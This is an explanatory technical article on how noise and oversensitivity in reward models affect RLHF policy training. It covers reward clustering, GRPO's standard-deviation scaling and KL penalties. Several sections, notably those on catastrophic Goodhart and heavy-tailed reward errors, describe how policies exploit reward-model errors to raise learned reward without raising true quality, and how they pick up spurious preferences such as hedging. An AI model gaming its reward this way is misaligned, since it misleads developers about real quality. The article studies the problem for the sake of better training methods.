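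A reward model can rank every better response above every worse one and still give different scores to nearly all equally good responses. Suppose a response of quality u scores s · u plus an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −s/2 and s/2, where s is the score gap between neighbouring quality levels. The score ranges of neighbouring levels touch but don't overlap, so the model never scores a worse response above a better one. But the scores of two equally good responses differ by s/3 on average. If s is 2, the average difference is 0.67, and with a KL coefficient of β = 0.05, this gap multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by more than 600,000.

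Ignoring small gaps helps only up to a point. If we measure τ in units of s, two errors differ by more than τ with probability (1 − τ)², so

specificity = 1 − (1 − τ)² = τ(2 − τ).

For neighbouring levels, the gap between the better and the worse response is τ or less with probability τ²/2, so

discriminative ability = 1 − τ²/2.

The average of the two is ½ + τ − ¾τ². Its derivative, 1 − 3τ/2, is zero at τ = 2/3, where the average reaches its maximum of 5/6.

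| Tolerance, in units of s | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| 1/3 | 94.4% | 55.6% | 75% |
| 2/3 | 77.8% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

If there are only two quality levels, we can get 100% on both measures by replacing scores below the halfway point between the levels with 0 and scores above it with 1. Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that discretising the scores (sorting them into a few steps) can remove oversensitivity without reducing discriminative ability.

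The 5/6 limit assumes that the errors are as large as they can be without putting any response in the wrong order. If the errors stayed within s/4, the scores of equal responses would differ by at most s/2 and those of unequal responses by at least s/2, so a tolerance of s/2 would give the original scores 100% on both measures too. The proof also assumes that we know where to put the cut-offs. A cut-off through the middle of a quality level separates half of the equal pairs at that level, and puts a full step between responses whose original scores might have been almost identical.

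With Gaussian errors, discretising puts fewer unequal pairs in the right order, even when the cut-off is ideal. Suppose the two levels are two standard deviations of the error apart. The original scores put 92.1% of unequal pairs in the right order and reverse the other 7.9%. After a cut halfway between the levels, 70.8% are in the right order, 2.5% are reversed and 26.7% are tied. Most of the loss is therefore in ties, which are less harmful than reversals because they don't train the policy to prefer the worse response. The average of the two measures is 72.0% after the cut and at most 67.7% before it, whatever the tolerance. The paper proves that discretising improves this average for every error size and every tolerance below s, but the improvement can be very small.

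### Wimbledon winners and other ties

Viswanathan and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". They scored six correct answers and two wrong ones with two public reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM. The table shows seven of the eight answers.

| Answer | Title won in 2019 | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
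| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 | 0.031 |

If people who ask this question usually mean the singles, that could justify a higher score for Djokovic, but it doesn't explain the different scores for Hsieh and Strýcová, who won the same title as partners. Skywork V1 scores Strýcová 6.5 higher than Hsieh, which under the Bradley–Terry model would mean that 99.8% of people prefer "Strýcová" as an answer. It also gives Farah, who won, a lower score than Sock, who did not win.

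Some differences in score between equally good answers follow patterns that a policy can learn. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art. They found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. They also found new biases towards the styles of particular language models and biases related to the order of answers.

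To measure oversensitivity more broadly, Viswanathan and colleagues used the Ties prompts, treating all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad. They rescaled each prompt's scores and set the tolerance at 0.10, about a tenth of the spread between those scores. This value gave the original scores their best average in most settings, so the choice doesn't put them at a disadvantage.

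At this tolerance, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 99.2% and a specificity of 42.4%. ArmoRM's figures were 93.3% and 35.4%. Skywork V1 therefore almost always separated a right answer from a wrong one, but it also separated most pairs of equally good or equally bad answers.

These results are close to what the uniform-error example predicts. The two quality levels together span 2s, so a tenth of the spread is 0.2s. At that tolerance, the formulas give a discriminative ability of 98% and a specificity of 36%. The agreement suggests that the example isn't too pessimistic, though it doesn't prove that real errors are uniform.

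Treating all wrong answers as equal is less convincing. "Pink" is a better attempt at naming a rainbow colour than "Tuesday", yet a reward model that scores "pink" higher gets a lower specificity score for making this sensible distinction. Reporting results for the correct answers separately would avoid this problem.

### Reward clustering

In practice, nobody knows the quality levels or the right places to cut. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore propose reward clustering, which groups the responses to each prompt without retraining the reward model:

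1. Score each response several times with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units on each pass. The standard deviation of a response's scores serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty about it. The default is four passes.
2. For each pair of responses, estimate the probability that their scores lie within a distance Δ of each other, treating the scores as independent Gaussians.
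3. Merge responses into clusters, starting with the most similar, as long as every pair in a cluster has a probability above a threshold p*.
4. Order the clusters by their average score and replace each response's score with the rank of its cluster, such as 0, 1 or 2.

If the scores of two responses have means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the probability in step 2 is

Φ((Δ − m₁ + m₂) / v) − Φ((−Δ − m₁ + m₂) / v), where v = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

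and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The paper's settings for Skywork V1 were Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8. If we apply them to the seven Wimbledon answers and assume each score has a standard deviation of 2, any two scores less than about 7.6 apart can share a cluster. Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh form the upper cluster, and Cabal, Farah, Sock and Hingis form the lower one. Clustering removes the gap between Hsieh and Strýcová and stops Sock from scoring higher than Farah. But it also ties two correct answers, Cabal and Farah, with two wrong ones, Sock and Hingis, and still ranks Cabal and Farah below the other correct answers.

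The setting for ArmoRM was Δ = 0.08, but its scores for these answers span only 0.053. Unless dropout makes the scores vary a lot, all the answers end up in one cluster, and the policy learns nothing from this prompt.

The merging rule merges two responses only when their scores are very likely to be close. Suppose two responses have almost identical average scores, but each has a standard deviation of 8. The probability that their scores lie within 10 of each other is only 62%, so the method would rank one above the other. For noisy rewards, the opposite rule seems more sensible, with responses ranked separately only when one is very likely to have the higher score. This may matter little in practice if dropout changes the scores by much less than Δ. In the experiments, using 3, 4, 8 or 12 passes made almost no difference, which would fit that explanation.

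On the Ties prompts, clustering raised specificity for all four reward models tested and lowered discriminative ability for all of them:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, before and after | Specificity, before and after | Ties score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 80.2 → 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.4 → 56.7 |
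| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 67.7 → 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 49.4 → 43.7 |

The average of the two new measures improved in every case, most for GRM. But this average gives equal weight to losing a real distinction between right and wrong responses and adding a spurious one between equally good responses. GRM lost 14.4 points of discriminative ability and gained 37.1 points of specificity, so it became worse if losing a real distinction does more than 2.6 times as much harm as adding a spurious one. The right weights also depend on how often a policy's samples are equally good.

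All four models scored worse on the benchmark after clustering. Its accuracy test requires every correct answer to beat every wrong one, so a prompt fails if even one correct answer is merged with a wrong one. GRM's pass rate fell from 83.3% of prompts to 35.3%. Viswanathan and colleagues fairly object that the Ties score penalises oversensitivity too little, but that doesn't make these failures harmless.

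The gain for Skywork V1 is also uncertain. Its specificity rises from 42.4% to 52.5% in the main results, but only to 43.6% at the default setting in the appendix that varies the number of passes, where its discriminative ability is 98.2%.

Simpler alternatives did worse on the average of the two measures. Averaging the scores from four dropout passes barely changed Skywork V1's results, with discriminative ability at 99.2% and specificity at 42.2%, as we would expect if the passes share the same errors. Splitting the responses at the median score raised specificity to 60.4% but cut discriminative ability to 67.6%, because it labels about half of the responses good regardless of how many are.

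Clustering reduced training speed from 64.3 to 55.8 prompts per minute, so a run took about 15% longer. Developers must also choose Δ and p* for each reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues chose theirs using only 13 handwritten prompts.

### Training policies on clustered rewards

The policy experiments used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and, in its standard form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This division makes oversensitivity worse. If eight equally good responses have scores that differ by a few hundredths, it enlarges those differences until they affect the policy as much as real differences in quality would. Clustering can give all eight responses the same reward, in which case their rewards do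 not change the policy.

In the first experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues built a bias into the preference labels. They sampled correct and incorrect responses to prompts with checkable instructions, some in confident language and some in hedged language. In most training pairs, the two responses had the same style and the label favoured the correct one. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the responses were equally correct and the label favoured the hedged one, which used words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

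With 20% spurious pairs, policies trained on the original scores got better at following instructions and then worse, but hedged more and more throughout. One policy answered a riddle with "a Casino" and kept adding "possibly" to its explanation as training continued. With 10% spurious pairs, performance still declined, but less sharply. Clustering curbed the hedging and preserved instruction-following. Clipping the most extreme scores worked well at 10% but failed badly at 20%.

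Although the spurious pairs were a minority, the hedged response was labelled better in all of them, and no pair compared a correct, confident response with an incorrect, hedged one. The labels therefore did not establish whether correctness or hedging mattered more, and which one the reward model favoured depended on chance differences in training. This makes the experiment a good test of a consistent bias, but a weaker test of the random errors that come from having few labels on near ties.

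In the second experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against each of the four public reward models. They used 60,000 prompts, half from mathematics and instruction-following datasets and half from real conversations. They ran each setting three times at β = 0.01 and three times at β = 0.05, and tested the policies on two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH) and one instruction-following benchmark (IFEval). They report that clustering improved scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and caused no significant regressions.

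The MATH results for three of the reward models are a reason to be cautious about the second claim. The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation in percentage points. The starting model scored 47.2.

| Reward model | β | Original scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 0.01 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork V1 | 0.05 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 0.01 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 |
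| Skywork V2 | 0.05 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 0.01 | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 |
| GRM | 0.05 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |

With Skywork V2 at β = 0.05, clustering lowered the mean from 51.6 to 33.4, probably because of one very low run. The standard deviation was 28.3, so if two of the three runs scored the same, they scored about 50 and the third scored about 1. Viswanathan and colleagues confirm that one run failed because the policy answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. They don't count the result as a regression because its error range overlaps with that of the original scores.

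That rule can't detect this kind of failure. If two of three runs score x and the third scores zero, the mean falls by x/3, but the standard deviation is x/√3, which is always larger. A method could therefore fail in a third of its runs without ever producing a significant regression. The failure may concern format rather than mathematical ability, and policies trained on the original scores sometimes failed in the same way. The policy trained on clustered ArmoRM scores at β = 0.01 also failed this way on MATH. One bad run doesn't prove that clustering is less stable than ordinary training, and three runs per setting are too few to show that it's safe.

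Skywork V2 also fell by 2.3 points at β = 0.01. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven.

In these results, a stronger KL penalty helped more than clustering. At β = 0.01, clustering raised GRM's policy from 39.5 to 45.9, still below the starting model. Raising β to 0.05 with the original scores gave 48.5. The stronger penalty also beat clustering for Skywork V1 (51.9 against 49.6) and Skywork V2 (51.6 against 47.8). At β = 0.05, clustering added less than a point for GRM and Skywork V1.

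Every run started from the same model and used GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group. A method without this rescaling might benefit less from clustering. The three benchmarks also don't test whether the policy still gives a variety of good answers, so they can't show whether clustering prevents the arbitrary shifts between equally good responses that motivated it.

### Whether quality comes in levels

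The definition of specificity requires a finite number of quality levels. Viswanathan and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that people can perceive only limited differences between responses, and that some responses are the best or worst possible. This is plausible for the Wimbledon question, where an answer either names a winner or doesn't, but harder to accept for an explanation or a letter.

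If each draft in a series of 21 drafts of an explanation has a true reward 0.1 higher than the one before, people would prefer the later of two neighbouring drafts only 52.5% of the time, but the last draft to the first 88% of the time. Sorting these drafts into levels means either treating the first and last as equal or assigning different levels to two drafts that people can hardly tell apart.

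If quality varies continuously, two responses are almost never exactly equal. As the paper notes, accuracy then reduces to discriminative ability, and specificity no longer measures anything. We could still ask whether nearly equal responses get similar scores, but the goal would be a score gap of the right size rather than zero.

Ignoring one small difference does little harm, but ignoring the same small advantage across many answers does more. For example, a reward model can learn, from many different pairs, that worked examples make answers slightly better. Clustering would discard that knowledge whenever a worked example was the only difference between two responses.

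The settings for Skywork V1 discard much larger gaps. With a standard deviation of 2, the method can merge two responses whose scores are 7 apart, although under the Bradley–Terry model the higher-scoring one would be preferred 99.9% of the time. This makes sense only if Skywork V1 greatly exaggerates differences in quality, as it seems to for the Wimbledon winners. Rescaling the scores would shrink the exaggerated gaps but keep the order, even where the order is wrong. Training a reward model on graded labels would also produce levels, based on people's judgements instead of a hand-tuned distance.

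Viswanathan and colleagues accept some researchers' argument that policies learn faster from reward models with widely spread scores, but only for spread between responses of unequal quality. They acknowledge that discretising scores could slow learning and lower the best performance a policy reaches. As the policy improves, more of its groups of eight responses may fall into a single cluster and receive the same score. GRPO's reward term then doesn't update the policy, even if one of the eight is slightly better than the rest.

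## What happens when policies are trained on noisy rewards

The calculations so far predict that label errors will carry over to the policy and that a small β will amplify them. Researchers can test this by deliberately reversing some of the labels, then comparing a policy trained on the altered data with one trained on the original data.

### Reversing labels on purpose

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, used PPO to train policies against two 3-billion-parameter reward models. One reward model learned from the original labels and the other from a copy with 30% of the labels reversed at random. On prompts from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the policy trained with the original-label reward model won 74.3% of its comparisons, and the policy trained with the noisy-label one won 48.7%.

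These figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be the two policies' win rates against each other. In the paper's usual procedure, GPT-4 compares each policy's response with the target response from supervised fine-tuning, the earlier training stage on example answers. The appendix on this experiment mentions no other judge or baseline. It also doesn't report ties, so a policy with a 48.7% win rate may still have won more often than it lost.

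During training, a separate reward model from the open-source OpenAssistant project scored the responses as a stand-in for human judgement. Its scores rose throughout the clean run but fell late in the noisy one, and the noisy policy also moved further from the reference policy.

Random flips alone don't explain that extra movement. A 30% flip rate shrinks small reward gaps to 40% of their size, and with the same β (0.05 in the paper's PPO runs), a policy trained on evenly shrunken gaps would stay closer to the reference policy. The noisy reward model probably added spurious gaps, since it could have memorised reversed labels during its two passes over the data. If the training code standardised the scores, as many PPO implementations do, it would also have enlarged both the shrunken gaps and the errors. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

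Zhang and colleagues also studied the noise already in the dataset. They tracked each pair's loss over several passes of training and used it to select three overlapping halves of the data. The half with the most variable losses included some pairs that people find hard to tell apart, so it probably contained many near ties. They fitted a reward model to each half and to the full dataset, then trained a policy against each reward model. The table gives wins, ties and losses as percentages.

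| Labels used | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Half with the lowest losses | 40.7 / 37.7 / 21.6 | 64.3 / 18.0 / 17.7 |
| Full dataset | 32.0 / 43.0 / 25.0 | 40.3 / 39.0 / 20.7 |
| Half with the highest losses | 20.3 / 49.7 / 30.0 | 34.0 / 46.0 / 20.0 |
| Half with the most variable losses | 25.3 / 27.3 / 47.4 | 23.3 / 58.7 / 18.0 |

On helpfulness, the policy trained on the hard-to-distinguish pairs lost almost twice as often as it won. On harmlessness, it mostly tied. The comparison doesn't isolate near ties, because other factors can also affect a pair's loss. A low loss doesn't prove that a label is good, since a reward model also fits labels that reflect a habit annotators share.

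### Noise rate and win rate

An older paper, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), measured the effect of noise rates from 5% to 50%. The experiment used DPO to train T5-Large, a model of 770 million parameters, on summarisation and dialogue. A larger T5 model supplied the correct labels and judged the results, so the researchers knew the exact noise rate. They measured how often the trained policy beat the model it started from.

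Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat its starting model at 45% noise, and did worse than the starting model only when the labels were completely random.

The drop steepens roughly as expected from the factor 1 − 2ε. Raising the flip rate ε from 10% to 20% cuts the average training signal from 0.8 to 0.6 of its clean value, a loss of a quarter. Raising it from 40% to 50% removes the remaining 0.2.

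Gao and colleagues compared uniform flips with two kinds of noise that fall mainly on close pairs, and found no significant difference at the same noise rate. Mistakes on close pairs might still do less harm, because choosing the worse of two similar responses loses little quality. A win rate would hide much of that difference, since it counts a narrow win the same as a clear one.

Raising β did not reduce the damage and sometimes made the results worse. This agrees with the Gaussian example, where a stronger penalty reduced the policy's total movement but not the share of that movement due to error.

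Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment using DPO on Llama-3.2-3B, a newer and larger model, with GPT-4 as the judge. In the table, each tie counts as half a win.

| Labels reversed | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.0% | 71.0% | 68.5% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 69.5% | 56.0% |
| 40% | 78.5% | 76.0% | 46.5% |

Summarisation lost 22 points, while helpfulness lost only 7.5. Harmlessness rose five points at 40% noise because many losses became ties, although the paper's GPT-4 evaluations used 300 prompts, so a rise of that size could be chance. A noise rate measured on one task is therefore a poor predictor of the damage on another.

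### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Noise in the reward itself can be surprisingly harmless. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training against an unreliable checker, such as an incomplete set of tests for a program. The checker accepts correct answers at one rate, the true-positive rate, and incorrect answers at another, the false-positive rate. Their analysis depends on the difference,

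J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

If p is the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer, then under GRPO it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether wrong answers disappear or take over. If the checker reverses a fraction ε of its verdicts, J is 1 − 2ε, and the policy learns as long as fewer than half are reversed. Noise still costs time. When the checker sometimes rejects correct answers, the probability of a wrong answer eventually falls in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t².

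In experiments on Python programming with Qwen-2.5-3B, accuracy on new problems likewise rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

This result is less reassuring for learned rewards. The analysis treats errors as random within each class of answers, so repeated sampling averages them out, but a reward model makes the same error every time it scores a given response. Suppose it always accepts a certain kind of confident wrong answer and accepts correct answers 90% of the time. Between these two kinds of answer, J is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so training favours the wrong one even if the reward model is accurate on everything else.

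Rad and colleagues also found that, in their model of GRPO, the correct answer that starts with the highest probability eventually displaces the other correct answers, even when the checker makes no errors. Some loss of variety therefore comes from the optimiser rather than from spurious reward gaps.

### How GRPO changes the size of a gap

GRPO gives each response in a group an advantage, a number that says how strongly to raise or lower its probability:

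advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. Suppose a reward model scores eight equally good explanations of why the sky is blue 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.07. For another prompt, eight responses range from garbled to excellent and score 0, 1, 2, up to 7. The second group's scores are 100 times as far apart, but its standard deviation is also 100 times as large, so the two groups get identical advantages.

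| | Equally good responses | Clearly different responses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores | 0.023 | 2.29 |
| Advantage of the top response | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Advantage of the bottom response | −1.53 | −1.53 |
| Best-to-worst odds factor at β = 0.05, original scores | 4 | e^140 |
| Best-to-worst odds factor at β = 0.05, divided scores | e^61 | e^61 |

The last two rows come from the closed-form odds formula, with the standard deviation held at its starting value. Real runs stop long before reaching factors this large, but the comparison shows the direction of the effect. Dividing scores by σ changes the solution in the same way as multiplying β by σ, so the first group trains as though β were 0.001. The developer has set one penalty for all prompts, but GRPO weakens it most on prompts whose scores are closest together.

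When a group has only two responses, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the reward gap, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. The advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores differ by 5 or by 0.0001.

Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A constant of 0.0001 would change the advantages in the first group by less than half a per cent.

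In a group of close responses, the sign of an advantage is also unreliable. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives how often Gaussian errors in a judge's scores put a response on the wrong side of the group mean. Subtracting the mean leaves an error with standard deviation s√(1 − 1/G), where s is the original error and G is the size of the group. The chance of the wrong sign is then

Φ(−d / (s√(1 − 1/G))),

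where d is the response's true distance from the group mean. Take a group of eight in which the error is as large as the true spread in quality. A response one standard deviation from the mean gets the wrong sign 14% of the time, and one at a fifth of that distance 42% of the time. If all eight are equally good, each sign is a coin toss, but the updates are still full-sized.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for the whole update. For reward noise of a given size, the smallest possible error in GRPO's estimate of the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. Halving the variance doubles this minimum error, and sampling twice as many responses only offsets the increase.

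### Evidence for and against the division

Several recent experiments have removed the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as true quality plus noise and argues that dividing helps when the scores are reliable, but hurts when they are noisy and close together. Removing the division improved its results with learned rewards, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

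*AlphaBet* (2026) trained a language model to forecast events, rewarding it according to how close its stated probabilities were to the outcomes. Paired runs differed only in whether they used the division. With the division, the model's probabilities became too extreme and scored progressively worse, though it picked the right outcome about as often. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, just as it does not reveal oversensitivity in a reward model.

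The most dramatic failure was in a recommendation task in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), where one run on Llama-3.2-3B diverged after about 850 steps and its KL divergence from the reference policy jumped from 0.6 to 47. The reward was the share of people who had named the recommended item. If one list in a group of eight matches an item that one person in 40 named, and the others match nothing, that list's advantage is 2.65, the same as if all 40 had named the item.

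That run lacked the paper's control on response length. With the control, a different model trained normally on the same kind of reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation even improved the results. The paper therefore presents the one-vote example as a worst case. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* also reports mixed effects. In one setting, the division shifted the balance between two answers by up to 0.19, and trained policies closely matched the prediction. On a public opinion benchmark, the division made little difference.

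Developers can avoid dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares how three popular methods treat it. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") leaves out the division. DAPO discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward, which works when responses are graded only as right or wrong. Neural reward models rarely produce such ties, so DAPO would keep our eight equally good explanations. Leaving out the division restores the original gaps between rewards but doesn't remove the errors in them.

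### The case for widely spread scores

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy learns slowly when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce, however accurately it ranks them. This is a reason to hesitate before making a reward model score similar responses alike, even if small gaps between scores are often noise.

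The update to a policy comes from differences in reward between its own samples. As the variance of the scores falls, the gradient shrinks, and the proof shows that it can't recover quickly during training. The time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance to a thousandth, which brings the scores about 32 times closer together, raises this minimum time by a factor of ten.

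To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. ArmoRM, one of the reward models from the Wimbledon example, served as the true reward. Five learned reward models differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own responses. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking exactly but had scores closer together.

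The compressed version of ArmoRM ranked every pair correctly, but true reward rose more slowly when the policy was trained with it than with less accurate reward models. After one pass over the data, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them deliberately built to be accurate but slow to train with, so the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy generally slows learning.

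This result supports GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which enlarges updates where the variance is low, only if the variance reflects real differences in quality. Suppose two prompts both have scores with a standard deviation of 0.02, but the differences reflect real quality on the first prompt and are all error on the second. Enlarging the updates speeds up useful learning on the first and arbitrary drift on the second. The spread of scores is the same in both cases, so GRPO can't use it to distinguish them.

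In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used publicly available reward models. RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every policy they tried and the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match.

We can roughly estimate how much of the variance in the learned scores in the first experiment tracked the true reward. If learned and true scores are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, that share is ρ², and a reward model ranks a fraction ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs correctly.

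| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Share tracking the true reward | Useful variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 23% | 0.146 |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 18% | 0.101 |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 7% | 0.023 |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | About 100% | 0.111 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

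On this estimate, more than three quarters of the variance in the best learned reward model was error, but the model still had more useful variance than compressed ArmoRM. A policy can therefore learn faster from a noisy reward model for a while. The estimate doesn't explain everything, because it implies that policies should learn fastest from ArmoRM itself, but a learned reward model gave better results in the first few passes.

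The advantage was temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models, and could decline. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with less divergence from the reference policy. Developers can tolerate more reward model error in a short run than in a long one.

ArmoRM is an imperfect measure of true answer quality, since it distinguished between most of the equally good answers in the specificity tests. Some of the "true" improvement in these experiments may just be policies learning ArmoRM's arbitrary preferences.

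### When the KL penalty contains the error

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the learned reward as true quality plus an error. They show that whether the KL penalty stops a policy from exploiting this error depends on how often the error is extreme.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−kx). Incomes and city sizes are common examples. The Gaussian has a light tail, because very large values are extremely rare.

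Suppose a policy copies the reference policy almost all the time, but with probability 1/x it picks a response whose error exceeds x. The average reward rises by about 1 or more, because about one response in x receives at least x in extra reward. The table shows the resulting KL divergence from the reference policy, in nats, for three distributions of the error.

| Chance that the error exceeds x | x = 10 | x = 100 | x = 1,000 |
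|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x² (heavy tail) | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| e^(−x) (light tail) | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Standard Gaussian (light tail) | 5.0 | 50 | 500 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence falls towards zero as the policy shifts probability towards rarer and more extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, for any heavy-tailed reward, there is a policy with an average reward as high as we like and a divergence as small as we like. They extend this result to language models, which write one token at a time and receive a reward for the finished text. If true quality has a light tail, such a policy ends up no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

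The closed-form solution fails in the same circumstances, because a heavy upper tail makes its normalising sum Z(x) infinite, however large β is.

Light tails remove this loophole, because a policy with limited divergence can then gain only a limited amount of reward. If the light-tailed error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper bound, then true quality rises without limit as β falls towards zero. The Gaussian example, in which quality rose by t²/β whatever the size of the error, is a special case.

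Both conditions are hard to meet. When the responses to a prompt are all equally good, no policy can improve quality, so the theorem gives no guarantee for near ties. Independence fails whenever the reward model's errors depend on how good a response is, which Kwa and colleagues say is probably the case for real reward models.

The Gaussian example shows how much this matters. If error and quality have covariance k, training changes average quality by

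(t² + k) / β.

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, the error has a standard deviation of 0.2, and their correlation is −0.6, perhaps because annotators overrate padding and padding makes answers worse. Then the covariance k is −0.012. At β = 0.05, the learned reward rises by 0.52 while true quality falls by 0.04, and a smaller β makes both changes larger. Quality falls even though every distribution in this example has a light tail.

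Kwa and colleagues found similar results without a KL penalty, using a simpler procedure that keeps only responses with a learned reward above some threshold. Under slightly stronger conditions, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to its starting level if the error is independent and heavy-tailed, whereas quality keeps rising if the error is independent and light-tailed.

### The tails of real reward models

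Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the Llama texts were close to Gaussian, as were the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed.

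Random samples rarely reach the tail of a distribution, so the researchers also used a search algorithm to find inputs with unusually high scores. The best input it found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama 7B-chat by about 13 nats, while the average reward would rise by only about 0.02.

The evidence favours light tails but is limited. The researchers measured the reward rather than its error, and they tested only two small reward models from before 2025. A sample of 16,000 texts also gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, while a policy 10 nats from the reference policy can concentrate on responses that make up one part in 22,000 of the reference policy's output. The researchers note that a model with a limited input length cannot formally have a heavy tail, because it has finitely many possible scores, so what matters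 in practice is whether its largest scores are extreme enough to have the same effect.

Even if reward errors are usually light-tailed, a policy can still come to favour some answers arbitrarily over others that are equally good. The KL penalty limits how far such a policy can pursue extreme rewards, but it doesn't prevent these arbitrary preferences. In the earlier example of many equally good responses, the error was Gaussian, and the policy still moved 2 nats with no gain in quality.

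### A bound for clipped penalties

When developers calculate the KL penalty from sampled responses, a few extreme log-ratios can destabilise training. Some developers therefore clip them, replacing any value beyond a threshold c with c or −c. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the combined effect of this clipping and the error in the reward model. For a fixed policy, the measured objective differs from the true one by at most

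(1 + 2βc) · a + C · √L + β · E[amount clipped]

with probability 1 − δ. For n prompts with K responses each,

a = √(ln(4/δ) / (2n)) + √(ln(4/δ) / (2nK)).

The first term accounts for sampling error and shrinks with more prompts. The third is the distortion from clipping, which more evaluation data cannot remove.

In the middle term, L is the reward model's mean squared error on responses like those it was trained on, and C measures how far the policy has moved from those responses. If the prompts stay the same and the training responses came from the reference policy, C is the square root of the average of (π/π_ref)² over the reference policy's responses.

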